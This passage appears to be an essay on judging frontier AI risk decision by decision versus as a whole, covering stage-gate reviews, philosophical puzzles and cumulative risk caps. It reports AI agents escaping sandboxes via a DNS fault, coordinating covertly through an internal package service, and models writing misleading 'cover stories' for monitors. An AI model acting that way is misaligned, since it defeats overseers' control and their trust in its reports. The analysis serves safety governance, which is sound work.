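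General-purpose models also make it hard to describe a setting. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most AI risk standards were written for systems with narrow uses. Applying these standards begins with identifying what a system is for and where it will operate, but people can use a public chatbot for almost anything and almost anywhere. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover a model's abilities after training it, and that customers may have no control over a supplier's updates to a model. OpenAI treats safety cases for training as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

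### OpenAI's reviews between stages

Since the July break-in, OpenAI has tied many of its checks to a model's move from one stage to the next. Under rules it published on 18 November 2026, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the model.

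The first of these moves, to internal use, matters because a model that had worked in isolation can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and computing infrastructure. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model behaves as intended and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of employees' work with a coding assistant. Before a release, it also reviews the alerts its monitors raised during internal use and invites outsiders to test the most capable models. This means each decision can use evidence from the previous stage.

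A review between stages can't catch a problem that arises during a stage. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a fault in DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. The model hadn't moved to a new stage, so only continuous monitoring could have detected the problem. OpenAI also runs the reviews itself. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any stage but does not seem to be required to.

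### What counts as not releasing?

In *The Alternatives and Consequences of Actions* (1966), the philosopher Lars Bergström showed that the alternatives to an act may not be obvious, though people who prefer to judge decisions often assume they are. If an act is right when no alternative open to the agent would have better results, then whether it is right depends on which alternatives are listed. The same act can have several acceptable lists, and it may be right on one and wrong on another.

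"Do not release" could mean waiting three months, limiting the model to staff, storing the weights unused, or deleting them. Suppose releasing a model today would do 6 units of good, keeping it internal would do 2, and releasing it in three months with a better filter would do 9. A board that compared releasing today only with internal use would favor release, but would change its mind if it also considered waiting.

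That mistake is easy to fix by putting every option on one list. But options can be more or less specific. "Release in three months" covers both a delay in which engineers improve the filter and one in which they work on something else, and its value depends on which happens. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a similar case in 1986. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. It would be best if he agreed and wrote the review, but if he agreed, he would never write it, and that would be worse for the editor than a refusal.

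Philosophers disagree about whether the professor should accept. Some say he should, because he could accept and then write the review. Others say he should refuse because of what he would actually do. An AI company can face the same problem. If it delayed the model, it could improve the filter and do 9 units of good. But perhaps it would instead move its engineers to the next model and release this one with the old filter, doing only 4. People who go by what the company could do will recommend the delay, while those who go by what it would do will recommend releasing today. So judging even a single launch date can depend on predicting how the company will act later, which makes it seem somewhat more like judging the company itself.

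### Effects nobody can foresee

Long-run effects are another difficulty. Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about them in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. Moving a launch from Monday to Tuesday will eventually change which children are born, and one of them might become a tyrant or cure a disease. But we have no more reason to expect a tyrant after a Tuesday launch than after a Monday one, so these possibilities cancel out when we compare the two dates. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it gives us little to worry about.

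Complex cluelessness is more troubling because we have good reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no sensible way to weigh them. Releasing a model that is very good at hacking may push rivals to hurry, but it may also frighten governments into regulating or help software companies fix their products in time. A well-informed person might think a wide range of probabilities for these effects is reasonable and be unwilling to settle on one. If release is better at one end of that range and worse at the other, the calculation doesn't settle whether to release the model.

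Greaves's argument applies both to individual decisions and to frontier AI as a whole, but it affects some decisions more than others. Two settings of a biology filter differ mainly in which questions the model answers over the next few months, so a company can often compare them without predicting the next fifty years. Building the most powerful model in the world is also a single decision, but it is much harder to compare with its alternatives, and its effects may be as hard to foresee as those of a whole deployment.

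Judging a whole is sometimes easier than judging its parts. The harm from smoking 200,000 cigarettes over a lifetime shows up clearly in death rates, but the effect of any one cigarette is too small to measure. Similarly, if AI models slowly made students worse at writing, we might detect the models' combined effect long before we could blame any one release.

Decisions and wholes seem to differ in degree. A single release permits a vast number of conversations with people the developer will never meet, and a whole deployment is made up of many such permissions. Wholes can also be accepted or rejected, as when a board closes its company or a government takes a model off the market. The cases differ in how many people would have to act together to bring about the alternative. One committee can delay a model, while preventing frontier AI altogether would have required an agreement among many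 companies and governments.

### When every step is reasonable

The best argument for judging frontier AI as a whole is that a series of sensible decisions can end in disaster. In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man he called the self-torturer, who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, so each week he has good reason to take the money. At the highest settings he is in agony and would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

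Unlike Parfit's thousand torturers, Quinn's man acts alone and hurts only himself, so neither better cooperation nor more concern for others would help him. Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. One more step will still look worthwhile when he gets there, but he has to refuse it because of his plan.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy replied in 1997 that the steps can't all be harmless. If the man described his pain many times at every setting, his average report would have to rise somewhere between settings 0 and 1,000. Some steps must therefore make him worse off on average, even if he doesn't notice at the time. On their view, he is wrong to assume that a step does him no harm because he can't feel it. If he knew how much each step harmed him, he could judge the steps one at a time and still stop before the pain outweighed the money.

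That is encouraging for those who want to judge each decision separately, but only if the risks of each decision are known. AI developers' tests are too crude to measure them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to identify, at a minimum, "substantial" increases in risk, and defines substantial as more than detectable. Risk can then build up unnoticed even if the baseline stays fixed. If a company's tests can detect only increases of at least half a percentage point in the yearly chance of a catastrophe, ten models that each bring a 0.4 per cent chance will all pass. If their risks are independent, the ten models together bring a yearly chance of about 3.9 per cent.

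Unlike the self-torturer, a developer can usually reverse a step by withdrawing a model, unless the weights have become public, and some releases lower the total risk. But a developer has less reason to stop than the self-torturer, who will eventually feel the pain himself, because it receives the income from a model while most of the danger falls on other people.

### Deployments that interact

Adding up the risks of individual models also leaves out what they might do together. The July break-in shows how even copies of similar systems can act together. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had meant to keep its agents separate, but they exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service that stored software packages, and got onto the internet through the same service. Testing a single agent would not have revealed this cooperation. It would also reveal little about a project like OpenAI's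 work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, which used 10,000 agents at once.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent auditors to assess a developer's safety practices as a whole. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component and draws a conclusion about the entire organisation. A model might pass every behavioural test while the company stores its weights on a badly protected server or its managers routinely ignore the safety team. They also point out that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They would attach conditions to each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when those conditions no longer held.

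Harm can also occur before any release. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so even perfect release decisions would not have prevented it. This is a strong objection to judging only releases, but a weaker one to judging decisions in general, because somebody chose to run the hacking test with reduced safeguards, and we can ask whether that was a mistake.

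A November 2026 Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), is a better example for those who would judge frontier AI as a whole. More than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. According to the report, staff are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

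The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. The report doesn't give the number of employees who have these doubts. But neither company denied the problem. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests.

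If the doubters are right, a company could make the correct decision about every release and still be heading for disaster. It could judge each new model too dangerous for the public and keep it for its staff, who would use it to build a stronger one. After several rounds, the company would have refused every risky launch but would still have models it could barely control. Reviews of each training run might prevent this, but they might also approve every run because it was only slightly riskier than the last. Someone therefore has to ask whether the company should continue the series at all.

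### Capping the total

One can also judge a policy or a portfolio, which falls between a single decision and everything a developer does. A policy is a rule for making many decisions, such as "no model goes to the public until staff have used it for two months". A portfolio is the set of models a developer has in use at one time. Both suit Quinn's advice to plan ahead, because a company can set its stopping point before it has a finished model and customers impatient for its release.

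A cap on cumulative risk is one such policy. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes the risk a developer may run as a budget to divide among different abilities. A company that wants to build better programming models, for instance, might accept more risk from cyberattacks and less from everything else. The paper suggests that experts should guide these choices, considering the benefits of each ability.

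Here is an invented example. A company lets no model into use if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. It also has a cap of 3 per cent a year for all its models together. Over several months it releases five models, and the earlier ones stay in use. If the risks are independent, meaning that a catastrophe caused by one model would make a catastrophe caused by another neither more nor less likely, the chance that at least one of the five causes a catastrophe is

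total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

where p₁ is the first model's yearly risk, and so on.

| Release | Its own yearly risk | Within the 1% limit? | Total yearly risk so far | Within the 3% cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9% | Yes | 0.90% | Yes |
| Second | 0.5% | Yes | 1.40% | Yes |
| Third | 0.8% | Yes | 2.18% | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.6% | Yes | 2.77% | Yes |
| Fifth | 0.9% | Yes | 3.65% | No |

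Reviewers who looked only at individual releases would approve all five. Under the cap, the company could release the fifth model only after cutting its risk to about 0.23 per cent or reducing the risk from the other models. Withdrawing the third model, for example, would bring the total down to 2.87 per cent. Whether that exchange is a good one depends on how useful the two models are, so a portfolio review should not automatically favour the earlier model.

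Independence is a strong assumption. If all five models share a flaw, the total could be as low as 0.9 per cent, the risk of the most dangerous model alone, and the company would be well within its cap. If no two models would cause a catastrophe in the same year, the total is the sum of the five figures, 3.7 per cent. The true total must lie between these two figures as long as each model's figure accounts for the presence of the others. If the company tested each model alone and the models can help each other escape, the total could be higher than 3.7 per cent.

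*CENTRY* (2026) makes a similar allowance in a method for dividing one AI system's risk budget among its data, hardware and models. The parts may not add up exactly to the whole, so guaranteeing the overall limit requires leaving room for any excess. The paper also explains that an overall limit can't replace limits on the parts, because one component may exceed its share of the budget while another uses less than its own. In the invented company, a model with a yearly risk of 2.5 per cent would satisfy the cap if it were the only one, but most people would want the 1 per cent limit to block it.

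A cap also has weaknesses. The company has to choose what period it covers, and a yearly cap can allow too much risk over a longer period. Ten years at 3 per cent a year would give a chance of about 26 per cent of at least one catastrophe. A bigger problem is that the risk estimates can be very imprecise. Anthropic's own figures for one kind of weapon covered a 400-fold range, and a company that can't distinguish 0.5 per cent from 5 per cent can't tell whether it has reached a 3 per cent cap. It could still adopt a cruder policy, such as limiting how many models with dangerous hacking skills it has in use at once, or requiring its board to review the whole portfolio before every major training run.

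A policy can also lead to the wrong decision. A company with a total risk of 2.9 per cent, under a cap of 3 per cent, might build a model that adds a small risk but prevents a larger one. A crude cap would block the model even though it made the world safer. The company could allow exceptions, but it would have to judge each one separately, and every one might look reasonable. It could also raise the cap to 3.2 per cent, then to 3.4, for equally plausible reasons. Quinn's man has the same problem if he can choose a new stopping point every week. A cap is therefore more likely to hold if someone outside the company, such as a regulator, has to approve any change.

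### What each method would catch

The methods differ most in the kinds of mistake they leave undetected.

| Problem | Judging each decision | Capping total risk | Judging the whole deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model has a filter that is too loose | Likely to detect it | Detects it only if it takes the total over the cap | May miss it if the other models do enough good |
| Several acceptable risks add up to too much | Misses it | Detects it if the estimates are good enough | Can detect it, but needs some standard for "too much" |
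| Agents that are safe alone become dangerous together | Misses it unless reviewers test them together | Misses it if the total is based on separate tests | Can detect it if assessors look for it |
| A model causes harm without ever being released | Detects it only if reviews cover training and internal use | Detects it only if the cap covers them too | Detects it only if "deployment" includes internal use |
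| Each training run is acceptable but the series is not | Misses it | Can force a halt when the total reaches the cap | Can detect it, but may not show which run to cancel |

Judging the whole deployment has the fewest outright misses in the table, but a favourable total can hide a bad choice, as it might with Anthropic's internal Model 2, and engineers can't tell from an unfavourable total what to change. Judging individual decisions can expose bad choices and show engineers what to change, but it has more outright misses. A developer that used both methods would therefore catch more problems than one that used only one.

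Judging frontier AI both as a whole and decision by decision would not help much if the evidence were bad, because reviewers of single decisions, portfolios and whole deployments all rely largely on the same tests and monitors. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If a model did this well enough, reviewers could approve it, count too little of its risk against the risk budget, and judge the whole deployment safer than it was.
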